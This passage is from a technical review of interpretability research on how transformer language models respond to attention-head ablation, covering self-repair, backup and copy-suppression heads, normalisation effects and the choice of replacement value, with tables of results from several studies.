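Rushing and Nanda offer a hypothesis about the rest, which they call iterative inference. Under this hypothesis, the stream holds a draft of the prediction, and many layers correct whatever errors remain in it. Once one head has moved the name, later heads that could have moved it have no error left to correct. Removing that head leaves the error in place and one of the later heads corrects it, so no head would need to have developed as a spare. As evidence, they report that the backup name movers also move names in some ordinary texts with the model intact. The backups also moved names on the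 original task when given the stream that the name movers normally read.

The hypothesis does not fit every head. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that previous-token heads and induction heads are not repaired, and heads that work in a chain, such as the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, do not simply correct a draft.

### Erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues had traced part of the recovery to whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda looked at the neurons within them. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a token's logit, and a later neuron that responds to it adds $-0.7x$, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. Removing the early component also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$, and the measured self-repair is $0.7x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, because the neuron has stopped opposing the missing component rather than replaced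 it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes such components as counterweights, which can make a model appear to repair itself.

A few neurons can have a large effect on how a model compensates for a removed head. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B and looked at the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. In over 40% of these cases, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP made up for at least a tenth of that effect. The neuron responsible changed with the text. In a similar experiment on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens.

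Thousands of other neurons changed too. Rushing and Nanda ranked the neurons in the final MLP of Llama-7B from those that did most to restore the logit to those that did most to lower it further. About 2,000 neurons at each end of the ranking accounted for more than 85% of the total change, ignoring signs, and the roughly 7,000 in between accounted for the rest. Much of the change from the two ends cancelled out.

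Random overlap could make many neurons shift slightly in either direction, but a pattern like this would also appear if thousands of neurons each made some use of the head's output. The measurement also covers only the neurons' contributions to one logit, and it does not show what caused any of them to change.

### An exact account of the recovery

These early studies used different models, tasks and ablations, which makes it hard to compare how much each mechanism matters. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the mechanisms together on the name task. They zero-ablated groups of retrieval heads, which attend to the correct name and raise its logit as the name movers do in GPT-2 small, and split the result as follows:

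$$H = D - R - B - N .$$

$D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads to the logit difference, and $H$ is how much the logit difference falls when they are removed. $R$ is the part recovered because copy-suppression heads suppress less. $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, removing the ten most important retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of this, and weaker suppression by the copy-suppression heads supplied 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The copy-suppression heads subtracted 0.41 logits in the intact model, so their suppression fell by more than three quarters.

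The recovery also occurs when heads are degraded rather than set to zero. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues left ten retrieval heads running but rounded their weights so coarsely that the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits. The logit difference fell by only 0.54.

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models and found that larger models recovered less. When the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, recovered about 0.12. One reason is that the small model's copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact model, compared with 0.2 in the large one, so the small model can recover more when those heads subtract less.

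Model size alone is a poor guide to how much recovery to expect. Pythia-6.9B recovered only about a third of its loss, while Chinchilla, at about the same size, recovered 70% of a somewhat smaller loss. These results seem to conflict, but the experiments differed. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers of Chinchilla, used factual prompts and followed the logit of a single token. Gupta and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of two names, which stays the same when both rise or fall equally.

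*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five clearest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of a model's advantage on repeated text, with the smallest losses in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large. This does not prove that other components took over after the removal, since other induction heads may have been doing the same work all along.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, report an extreme case in a small attention-only transformer that continues number sequences. Removing all eight heads from one layer hardly changed the model's accuracy on partly corrupted sequences. This result is an average over layers, so one layer could still matter a great deal. Garg and Beck also did not measure which components responded to the removal.

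### Downstream breakage

Self-repair is negative when later components perform worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda called this case downstream breakage and set it aside. Of their categories, it is the closest to interference, because it would include unwanted side effects on later components.

Their measure gives only the net effect of repair and breakage. A self-repair of 0.3 could mean that later components restored 0.3 and nothing else happened, or that some restored 0.8 while others lost 0.5. One has to prevent the repair to see the breakage it hides.

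Gupta and colleagues did this for a different purpose. They removed the retrieval heads again, but forced selected later heads to produce the same output at the final position as in the intact model. The removed heads had directly contributed 0.7 to 0.9 logits. The table shows how far the logit difference fell, as a percentage of that contribution. A negative number means it rose.

| Pythia model | All later heads free to respond | Backup heads held fixed | Backup and copy-suppression heads held fixed |
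|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | −8% | 10% | 91% |
| 1B | −28% | −16% | 103% |
| 1.4B | −4% | 50% | 66% |
| 2.8B | 54% | 148% | 199% |
| 6.9B | 68% | 81% | 109% |
| 12B | 68% | 103% | 120% |

With the backup and copy-suppression heads held fixed, the loss was greater than the removed heads' direct contribution in the three largest models, and very slightly greater in the 1B model. In the 2.8B model, it was twice the direct contribution. Something else in these models must have started to contribute less to the right answer, and the backup and copy-suppression heads had been masking this effect.

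This is breakage by Rushing and Nanda's definition, but it doesn't have to involve unrelated parts of the model. Some of the retrieval heads may supply information that later heads need for the same task, as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small do for the name mover heads. Holding heads fixed can itself cause damage, because it combines outputs from the intact model with a residual stream that no longer matches them.

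The number of heads that respond also varies. In the 1B model, one head was enough to account for 90% of the attention heads' helpful response, while in the 12B model it took 34. Holding those heads fixed caused a loss of about 0.30 logits, although the net response of all eligible heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that many small responses partly cancel, but they have not yet tested this.

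They also traced how the disturbance reaches the backup heads. Removing the retrieval heads' output everywhere raised the backups' contributions, but removing it only from the input to selected later heads hardly raised them or even lowered them slightly. The backups therefore seem to respond mainly to changes that other components pass on. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, McDougall and colleagues found weights that connect a name mover directly to the queries of backup heads. If the indirect route is common, comparing two heads' subspaces will miss many of the ways removing one can affect the other.

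### Removing heads for one task and testing another

The experiments described so far test only behaviours that the removed heads help produce. Early work on pruning, which deletes parts of a network to make it smaller, gives a rough indication of how removing heads affects other behaviours. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that they could delete many heads from a trained transformer with little loss in overall performance. Most heads evidently do not support everything else the model does, though an overall score can hide serious damage to a particular ability.

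*Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) trained the language model BERT on several tasks at once, pruned the heads that mattered for one task and tested the model on the others. The more of these heads two tasks shared, the harder it was to damage one task without damaging the other. Shared use of heads can produce this pattern without any interference.

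Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison in recent language models, in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They looked for heads needed for mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming in six Llama and Qwen models. They switched off random sets of heads and used regression to estimate how much each head contributed to the score. This took 100 to 400 runs per task, while testing every head separately would have taken up to 1,920. The method assumes that few heads matter for a task and that their effects roughly add up.

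Zero-ablating the five most important heads for mathematics lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 23 to 61 percentage points, while average scores on four general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points. Across all the tasks, the general scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In these models, removing heads that are important for one task usually has small effects on everything else, at least as measured by accuracy on multiple-choice questions. This measure misses any change that doesn't affect which answer the model ranks highest.

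The exceptions were heads that turned up in the search for several different tasks. Bair and colleagues called these universal heads, excluded them from those results and studied them separately. Removing just one could ruin a model, as these examples show. The figures are changes in percentage points.

| Model | Head removed | Mathematics | Programming | Swearing and rhyming | General benchmarks |
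|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −8.0 | −25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.23 | −66.1 | −48.7 | −3.8 | −32.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

Without head 1.29, Llama 3.1 8B often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on mathematics problems. When asked for various programs, it kept writing a function that checks whether a number is prime. Yet its scores for swearing and rhyming hardly changed. Removing head 0.3 from Qwen 2.5 7B raised the same scores by 21 points.

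All the universal heads are in the first two layers, so removing one changes the input to nearly every later component. One of them, head 0.31 in Llama 3.1 8B, attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text. Bair and colleagues suggest that it may help later heads attend to that marker when they have nothing to copy. If so, the head would be useful in many tasks, and removing it would do damage even if its output did not accidentally overlap with anything else.

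Other heads seem to matter for a task's format rather than its subject. In the two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced scores to near chance both on MMLU and on a test of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. Both tests use multiple-choice questions about facts. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that one head in Gemma 4 31B was the most important both for copying sequences and for adding binary numbers. The same head copies words in English text, so the two tasks may share a copying step.

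### The problem of showing that an effect is specific

Finding that a head's removal damages one task does not show that the head belongs to that task alone. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested this on GPT-2 small with a copying task. The model reads four random words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Huang used half of the examples to find the five heads whose removal did the most harm, and the other half to measure the harm. The control task was addition, which GPT-2 small cannot do at all, so Huang tracked the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

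Removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word in the copying task by 0.412 on average, equivalent to cutting its probability by about a third. Removing a randomly chosen head lowered it by only 0.029. Removing one of the five heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum in the addition task by about 0.27, equivalent to cutting its probability by about a quarter.

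The remaining difference of 0.139 was not clearly larger than chance would produce, since about 8% of randomly chosen sets of heads favoured copying over addition by at least as much. In a larger repeat of the experiment, the difference shrank to 0.056 and that share of random sets rose to 27%. DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, did show a clear difference.

Four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers, like the universal heads in Llama and Qwen. None is a layer 5 induction head, though those seem well suited to this task. An early head can score highly on almost any task because so much later computation depends on it, so ranking heads by how much their removal hurts performance tends to pick out heads with broad effects.

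A programming error can also make effects look unrelated. Huang found code that was supposed to remove one head by overwriting a block of 64 numbers in the attention layer's output. The output matrix has already mixed the heads by that stage, so each of those numbers contains contributions from all twelve. The results had almost no correlation with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

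A head's role may also depend on which other heads are active. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) scaled the output of every head in four Llama 3 models by an adjustable factor between 0 and 1, and tuned all the factors together to improve performance on a task. They then repeated the tuning with a slight pressure towards keeping heads, and again with a slight pressure towards removing them. They classed heads as facilitating if they stayed on under both pressures, interfering if they went off under both, and irrelevant if they followed the pressure. "Interfering" here means that the model does the task better without the head, whether or not the head's subspace overlaps with others.

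Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times from different random starts. On grammar tasks, 51% to 59% of the heads counted as interfering in at least one run, but at most 0.2% did in all ten. The same head could help or harm depending on which other heads the procedure had kept. A label such as "a head for grammar" therefore describes a head within a particular combination of heads. A head that looks irrelevant in the intact model may matter once another is removed.

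Nam and colleagues also tried to remove one ability while preserving a closely related one. A model can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt or from a written instruction. They tuned the controls on five word tasks and tested the result on a sixth, forming plurals. When they suppressed instruction-following, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with instructions and only to 92% with examples. When they suppressed learning from examples, accuracy fell to 0% with examples but also to 21% with instructions, even though the procedure was meant to preserve instruction-following. This suggests that some heads serve both abilities.

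### Whether overlap causes the side effects

None of these studies isolates overlapping subspaces as the cause of a side effect. They measure task scores or how much components contribute to a few logits. To attribute a side effect to overlap, a study would have to identify the directions through which the damage spreads and show that the affected components did not need the signal in those directions. The experiment by McDougall and colleagues comes closest to meeting the first requirement because it separates the name direction from the rest, but it studies heads that do the same job.

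Whether performance on another task rises or falls can help explain why removing a head affects it, but most of these studies do not use this information. If the head's output is only noise to that task, removing it should leave performance unchanged or slightly better. A drop suggests that the model used the head for the task, that it had adapted to the head's average output, or that the replacement output disrupted later components. The heads that Nam and colleagues call interfering fit the noise explanation better, because a task improves without them. But a copy-suppression head would also count as interfering on the name task, even though it has a clear function.

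Bair and colleagues, Huang, and Nam and colleagues all removed heads by reducing their output to zero. This also removes each head's average output, to which other components may have adapted. A useful next step would be to repeat the cross-task tests, replacing each head's output with its average at each position. If the damage to other tasks largely disappeared, those tasks would have depended on a constant the head supplies, not on the information it carries. If the damage remained, it would be more likely that the head contributes to more than one task.

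## How much of the effect comes from normalisation

Removing a head can also affect components that read from directions the head doesn't write to, because the model divides the whole stream at a token position by one number before they read it. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), where one head wrote the 3 and another wrote the 4. A neuron that reads along (1, 0) has a virtual weight of zero with the second head. If the divisor is the vector's length, 5, the neuron receives 0.6. Zero-ablating the second head changes the stream to (3, 0) and the divisor to 3, so the neuron receives 1.

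This is not interference as defined here, because the head's output does not overlap with the direction the neuron reads. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the link as zero-sum, meaning that normalisation scales all the other components down when one component's output grows, and scales them up when an ablation removes that output.

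In a real model, one head makes up much less of the stream. If its output is perpendicular to everything else in the stream, removing it scales up the other contributions by 2% when the output is about 20% as long as the stream. If the output points the same way as the stream, it only has to be 2% as long to have the same effect.

### Neurons that work through the divisor

Some neurons affect the output mainly by changing the divisor in the final normalisation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies entropy neurons, which sit in the last MLP and have unusually large output weights. In GPT-2 small, these neurons write almost entirely along about a dozen directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Their output makes the residual stream vector longer, which increases the divisor and shrinks all the logits. The model becomes less confident,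 but its top prediction rarely changes.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) had already described one such neuron and another with the opposite effect. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found evidence that a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder regulates confidence through RMSNorm in a similar way.

Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, first letting the final normalisation divisor change and then holding it fixed. Fixing the divisor removed much of the effect on the loss for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. All logits share the divisor, so every neuron affects every logit through it, but for most single neurons this effect is too small to matter.

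### From the divisor to the logits

Rushing and Nanda derived a formula for the effect of the final normalisation when an experimenter ablates a head that no other component reads from. Let $r$ be the final stream, $S$ its divisor and $u$ the unembedding row for a token, so that the token's logit is $u \cdot r / S$. The ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta h$ and the divisor to $S'$. The new logit is

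$$\text{logit}' = \frac{u \cdot (r + \Delta h)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{u \cdot r}{S} + \frac{u \cdot \Delta h}{S}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets is the original logit. The second is the change in the head's direct effect, $\Delta \text{DE}$, measured with the original divisor. Subtracting the original logit gives

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{DE} .$$

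Suppose the ablation shortens the stream so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributed 0.5. A second token has a logit of 12, to which the head contributed nothing.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token | 15 | 14.79 | −0.21 |
| Other token | 12 | 12.24 | +0.24 |
| Difference | 3 | 2.55 | −0.45 |

Normalisation offsets 58% of the damage as measured by the correct token's logit, which falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, but only 10% as measured by the difference between the two tokens' logits, which falls by 0.45. The measures disagree because normalisation also raises the other token's logit.

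The choice of measure may help explain why normalisation's share varies between studies. Gupta and colleagues measured the logit difference on the name task in GPT-2 XL, and only about 0.14 of the 0.97 logits of repair were left to attribute to normalisation. Rushing and Nanda used only the correct token's logit, after shifting all the logits to average zero. The shift matters because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but alters the first term of the formula.

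### Measurements in Pythia and GPT-2

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio $S/S'$ for L11H2, a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. They chose this head because it shows the effect well. They ablated the head on a million tokens and looked at the 2% where its direct effect was largest.

| Ablation | Tokens with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

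They suggest that when a head strongly predicts the correct token, other components usually predict it too, so the head's output points partly the same way as the rest of the stream. Removing it then shortens the stream considerably. A replacement output from another text is unlikely to point that way, but it can add some length back, whereas zero ablation adds none.

Zero-ablating a head in the last layer can shorten the stream by about 5%. With a ratio of 1.05 and a logit of 15, the first term of the formula is 0.75, so removing any head with a direct effect below about 0.7 would raise the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises for another head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. The type of ablation does not always matter this much. For one head in GPT-2 small, all three types changed the divisor by similar amounts.

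To estimate how much normalisation contributes to self-repair for heads in general, they added up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLPs and attributed the rest of the self-repair to the final normalisation. They divided this remainder by the ablated head's direct effect on each token, again using the top 2% of tokens, and limited the result to between 0% and 100%. It averaged around 30% in many layers of several models.

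Rushing and Nanda warn that this figure shows that the effect exists but is not a precise measure of its size. Extreme values made the averages meaningless without the cap, but the cap can make the average too high. If normalisation restored 60% of the direct effect on half the tokens and removed a further 60% on the other half, the true average would be zero, but the capped average would be 30%.

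The paper also describes the figure in one place as 30% of self-repair, which is different from 30% of a head's direct effect. If the model made up for 60% of a head's direct effect, and normalisation alone made up for 30%, normalisation would account for half of the self-repair.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found a large effect in GPT-2 small without using a cap. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream and recalculated the correct token's logit with the new divisor. Direct logit attribution, which keeps the old divisor, was off by 49% of the average size of the true change (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). This figure ignores the direction of the errors, so it includes cases where normalisation made the loss larger.

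### A much smaller estimate

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu attribute at most 4.5% of the response they studied to normalisation. They asked models whether factual statements were true or false. They shifted, rather than deleted, the activations of one or two MLP neurons, moving them towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer and, in some runs, well beyond those values. They then measured the change in a later neuron's contribution to the difference between the "true" and "false" logits. The estimate of normalisation's share comes from 50 pairs of statements in each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

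If only the divisor changed, a neuron's contribution would change from $E$ to $(S/S')E$. The figure of 4.5% comes from a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B whose contribution went from −2.86 to +4.08 under the strongest intervention, a change of 6.94. The ratio $S/S'$ was 0.89, so normalisation could explain (0.89 − 1) × (−2.86), or about 0.31, of that change. It could not explain the change of sign, because the ratio is always positive. In six of the twelve cases that Ahmad and colleagues list, normalisation alone would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction.

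The two estimates differ partly because the interventions differ. Deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, but the strongest intervention in Qwen lengthened it by replacing one signal with a larger opposing one. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation can matter when a component is deleted, and recommend holding the divisor fixed in that case.

The two studies also measured different things, so they would have reported different shares even for the same ablation. Suppose the ratio is 1.02 again, and a later neuron that contributed 1.0 to the correct token's logit responds to the ablation by writing 50% more. Its contribution rises to 1.5 × 1.02 = 1.53. By Ahmad and colleagues' calculation, normalisation explains 0.02 of that 0.53 rise, or about 4%. Yet the same ratio adds 0.3 to a logit of 15, because it scales up every contribution. Normalisation can therefore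 explain very little of any one component's response and still have a large effect on a token's logit.

### Holding the divisor fixed

The experiments so far cover only the final normalisation, but every attention layer and MLP also reads a normalised stream. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested all of these normalisation steps together in GPT-2 small. They zero-ablated the three name movers on the name task, then measured how much more each remaining head mattered by comparing how far ablating it moved the predictions in the intact and damaged models. They then repeated the experiment with every divisor fixed at its value in the intact model.

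| | Average growth, divisors free | Average growth, divisors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight backup name movers | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.001 | −0.030 |

With the divisors fixed, the backup heads kept 81% of their growth, so normalisation does not create the backup behaviour. The average for the other heads fell by 0.029, about twice the 0.014 drop for the backup heads. Changes in the divisors had therefore made heads with no known backup role seem more important. This is good evidence that normalisation spreads the effect of an ablation to apparently unrelated heads, although an average could hide large differences between them.

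Fixing the divisor also made the backups easier to identify. When Gong and colleagues sorted the heads by growth, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 98.3% of the time, up from 94.1%.

Rescaling sometimes limits the damage from an ablation. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines models in which a few coordinates of the stream take extremely large values. Removing these coordinates can greatly change the normalisation divisor. The experiment set four of them to zero at the input to every full-attention layer. The table gives average scores on four tests of finding information in text.

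| Model size | Intact | Coordinates removed | Coordinates removed, divisor fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 28.9% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 47.1% | 28.9% | 22.3% |

Fixing the divisor keeps the remaining coordinates at their usual values when the layer reads them. In the smaller model, this undid a little under half of the damage, so rescaling had caused that part. In the larger model, fixing the divisor lowered the score further, so rescaling had been limiting the damage. These interventions removed coordinates throughout the network, which is much more drastic than removing one head.

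Another approach is to study a model without normalisation. Baroni and colleagues replaced the divisors in GPT-2 with constants, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. Compared with normally fine-tuned models of the same size, the loss on web text was 0.067 nats higher for GPT-2 small and 0.025 nats higher for GPT-2 XL. In the modified models, direct logit attribution was exact, and ablating the three main entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium no longer affected the loss.

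Repeating the standard head ablations in these models would show how much self-repair remains without rescaling, but Baroni and colleagues did not do this. The comparison would be imperfect, because removing normalisation also made the models overconfident and changed how strongly they attend to the first token.

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if one replaced part of the stream. Many researchers had blamed normalisation for its errors, but on the name task it was no more accurate in the modified GPT-2 small than in the original. Other nonlinear steps, such as the softmax in attention or the activation functions in MLPs, probably cause most of those errors.

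### Normalising before or after a head reads

Where a model normalises affects whether two subspaces can stay independent. Most current transformers use Pre-Norm, which normalises the stream before a head applies its query, key and value matrices. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) compares this with QKV-Norm, which normalises the queries, keys and values instead.

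Suppose the stream contains a position signal of length 3 and a perpendicular word signal. Under Pre-Norm, a head that reads only position receives a signal of length 0.6 if the word signal has length 4, but 0.83 if it has length 2. Menary and colleagues prove that Pre-Norm keeps subspaces fully independent only if they are perpendicular and the signal in each has a constant length. Under QKV-Norm, the head extracts the position signal before normalising it, so the word signal has no effect. The subspaces then only have to be linearly independent, meaning that no signal in one can be built from signals in the others.

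Even if a Pre-Norm model had learned the ideal arrangement, zero-ablating a head that supplied one of the signals would change the total length of the residual vector and so rescale all the other signals. Under QKV-Norm, the ablation would not directly affect heads that did not read that signal.

Menary and colleagues trained small models to do addition and found that Pre-Norm came fairly close to the ideal. About 90% of the vectors its heads attended to had lengths within 20% of the median. QKV-Norm allowed a wider spread. Better separation of subspaces did not make the model generalise better. The two were about equally accurate on problems like those in training (91.4% for Pre-Norm and 91.0% for QKV-Norm), but on more complex ones Pre-Norm scored 66.7% and QKV-Norm 46.8%.

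They also predicted a failure they call circuit collapse, in which a head that attends almost entirely to one token suddenly switches to another. Rescaling the query alone cannot cause this, because it multiplies every token's score by the same factor. The keys have to change by different amounts. If the attended token scores 20 and the runner-up 15, the runner-up's key has to grow by a third relative to the attended token's key. If the scores are 100 and 95, relative growth of about 5% is enough.

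Adding random noise to the lengths of the queries and keys in one layer at a time caused 1% of the sharply focused attention patterns to collapse at a noise level of 11%. In two variants of the model, the same rate occurred at 7.5% and 5.5%. When much weaker noise of 1% affected the queries, keys and values in all layers at once, accuracy dropped by about 10%. Further tests suggested that the heads responsible were mostly those that spread their attention over several tokens.

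These results show how sensitive one small model is to simulated noise. Menary and colleagues did not ablate any heads or observe a collapse caused by normalisation itself. Their noise was also independent for each vector, whereas removing a head changes the divisor for everything a later layer reads at that position. If the keys at all positions grew by the same 2%, no head would switch to a different token, though attention would become slightly more focused.

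## How the replacement value changes the result

Ablating a head replaces its output with another value, and later components respond to that replacement value as well as to the loss of the head's information. If a side effect appears with one replacement value but not with another, the lost information alone can't explain it.

### States that no text produces

The replacement value can itself cause a side effect, as in this invented example. Heads A and B both detect whether a sentence is in the past tense. Each writes 1 along its own direction if it is and −1 if it is not, so on real text the stream contains either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A later neuron subtracts A's signal and 0.5 from B's signal, then applies a ReLU. The two signals always cancel, leaving −0.5, so the neuron never fires.

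If we ablate head A on a past-tense sentence and substitute its output from a present-tense sentence, the stream contains (−1, 1) and the neuron outputs 1.5. With zero ablation, the stream contains (0, 1) and the neuron outputs 0.5. Mean ablation gives the same result if both tenses are equally common, because A's average output is then zero. The neuron plays no part in how the intact model handles these sentences, although these results make it look as if removing A disturbed an unrelated neuron.

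*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls this a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or group of components that is inactive on natural inputs in some context but becomes active under an intervention. The paper calls a state divergent if real inputs of the intended kind never produce it. Resample ablation can produce a divergent state even though the substitute is an ordinary output for head A, because the outputs of A and B always agree on real text and the substitute may not agree with B's output. Substituting the average can also produce a divergent state, since the average is 0 and A never writes 0. Divergence is sometimes harmless, for instance when no later component responds to it.

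Researchers disagree about how often interventions work through dormant pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) makes this easier to test by adding pathways that have no effect on the usual test prompts to a pretrained model. Researchers then know which interventions activate these pathways and can check whether a method detects the activation. The paper also cites Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found that estimates from replacing activations include interactions between components, and that these interactions grow as the replacement gets further from the original activation.

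Some interventions seem to keep the residual stream within its normal range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared altered states in Gemma 3 with natural ones from 3,000 trials. The interventions changed the length of the residual stream vector by a factor of 0.91 to 1.10, while natural states at the same positions mostly differed by factors of 0.90 to 1.11. The cosine similarity between the altered and original states stayed above 0.99. The interventions moved the stream about equally far at several token positions but had their specific effect at only one, which is good evidence against general disruption.

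The similarity figures are less reassuring than they look. Natural states at the same position typically had similarities of 0.997 or more with each other, so a large shared component must dominate the measure. Adding a perpendicular signal of length 0.7 to a stream vector of length 10 still gives a similarity of 0.998 with the original, even if that signal never occurs on real text.

### Findings that depend on the substitute

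Some published effects disappear when researchers change the replacement. Several examples involve circuits, which are small sets of components or connections that can perform a task with everything else ablated. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits found on one group of inputs seemed to work slightly better on that group than on others. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resample ablation (p ≤ 0.028) but in none with mean ablation, and it reversed in two models with zero ablation. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled activations rather than to real specialisation. The comparison with mean ablation is weaker for the larger models, where the connections common to all the circuits scored close to zero.

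*Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections, and replaces ablated connections with values resampled from altered prompts. With mean ablation instead, the circuits for completing code documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The results seem to become more sensitive to the replacement value as more connections are ablated, so the choice should matter less when removing a single head.

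There is no agreed standard for the replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation for its main experiments and repeated them with mean ablation, because zero has no special meaning in the model. *Thinking Sparks!* kept zero ablation because mean ablation often did not distinguish one group of heads from another. It therefore treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model depends on the head's full output, including its average.

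### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson propose replacing a component's output with whichever constant does the least damage, which they call optimal ablation. If $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction and $M(x; a)$ is its prediction with the constant $a$ in place of the component's output, they choose

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. There is no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the average output and adjust it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains its constants in a similar way for up to 1,000 steps. However, it minimises the error on the correct answers, so its constants could also make up for mistakes of the intact model.

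No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss than the best constant. Resample ablation, for example, amounts to picking a constant at random. If three equally likely substitutes produce average losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, resampling from them gives an average loss of 0.5, while the best constant gives 0.2 or less. Both methods remove the same information, so Li and Janson attribute the entire difference to spoofing, the misleading effect of the substitute.

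They compared the methods on the name task in GPT-2 small, ablating each attention head and each MLP separately. The first column of numbers shows how much of the damage remained for the median component when they used the best constant instead. The second compares each method's ranking of the components with the ranking they got from a more careful substitute, the component's output on the same sentence with different names.

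| Replacement | Damage remaining with the best constant | Rank correlation with the name-swapped substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, the replacement value caused about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs in total, and Wang and colleagues traced most of the name task to 26 heads, so the median component probably has little or no role in the task. Much of the harm from removing an apparently unrelated head may therefore come from the value put in its place.

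The replacement value also affects how good a known circuit looks. With optimal ablation, the hand-built circuit from Wang and colleagues looks close to the best possible, since the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. With the other methods it looks poor, since circuits with fewer connections had losses 84% to 85% lower.

A third experiment suggests that a bad substitute can make effects look more widespread than they are. To find where GPT-2 XL stores facts, researchers corrupt the subject of a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restore part of the network and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. With random noise as the corruption, restoring five consecutive attention layers near the middle of the network seemed to recover 7.0% on average. When Li and Janson used the best constant instead, restoring the same layers recovered only 1.7%,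 but the highest recovery among all such groups rose from 20.2% to 42.6%.

Optimal ablation has limits as a test for side effects. Li and Janson acknowledge that every possible constant may give later components misleading information, so some spoofing can remain. The best constant also depends on the texts used to find it. A constant that preserves predictions about names could still disrupt how the model closes brackets, so an experimenter would have to fit a separate constant for brackets or fit one to ordinary text. The best constant may also be a value the head never produces, chosen because it does little harm.

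### Freezing the attention patterns

Another way to narrow down a side effect is to block some of the routes by which it can spread. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic do this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by freezing the attention patterns of later heads. They call the procedure a pattern-preserving ablation, as opposed to a full ablation.

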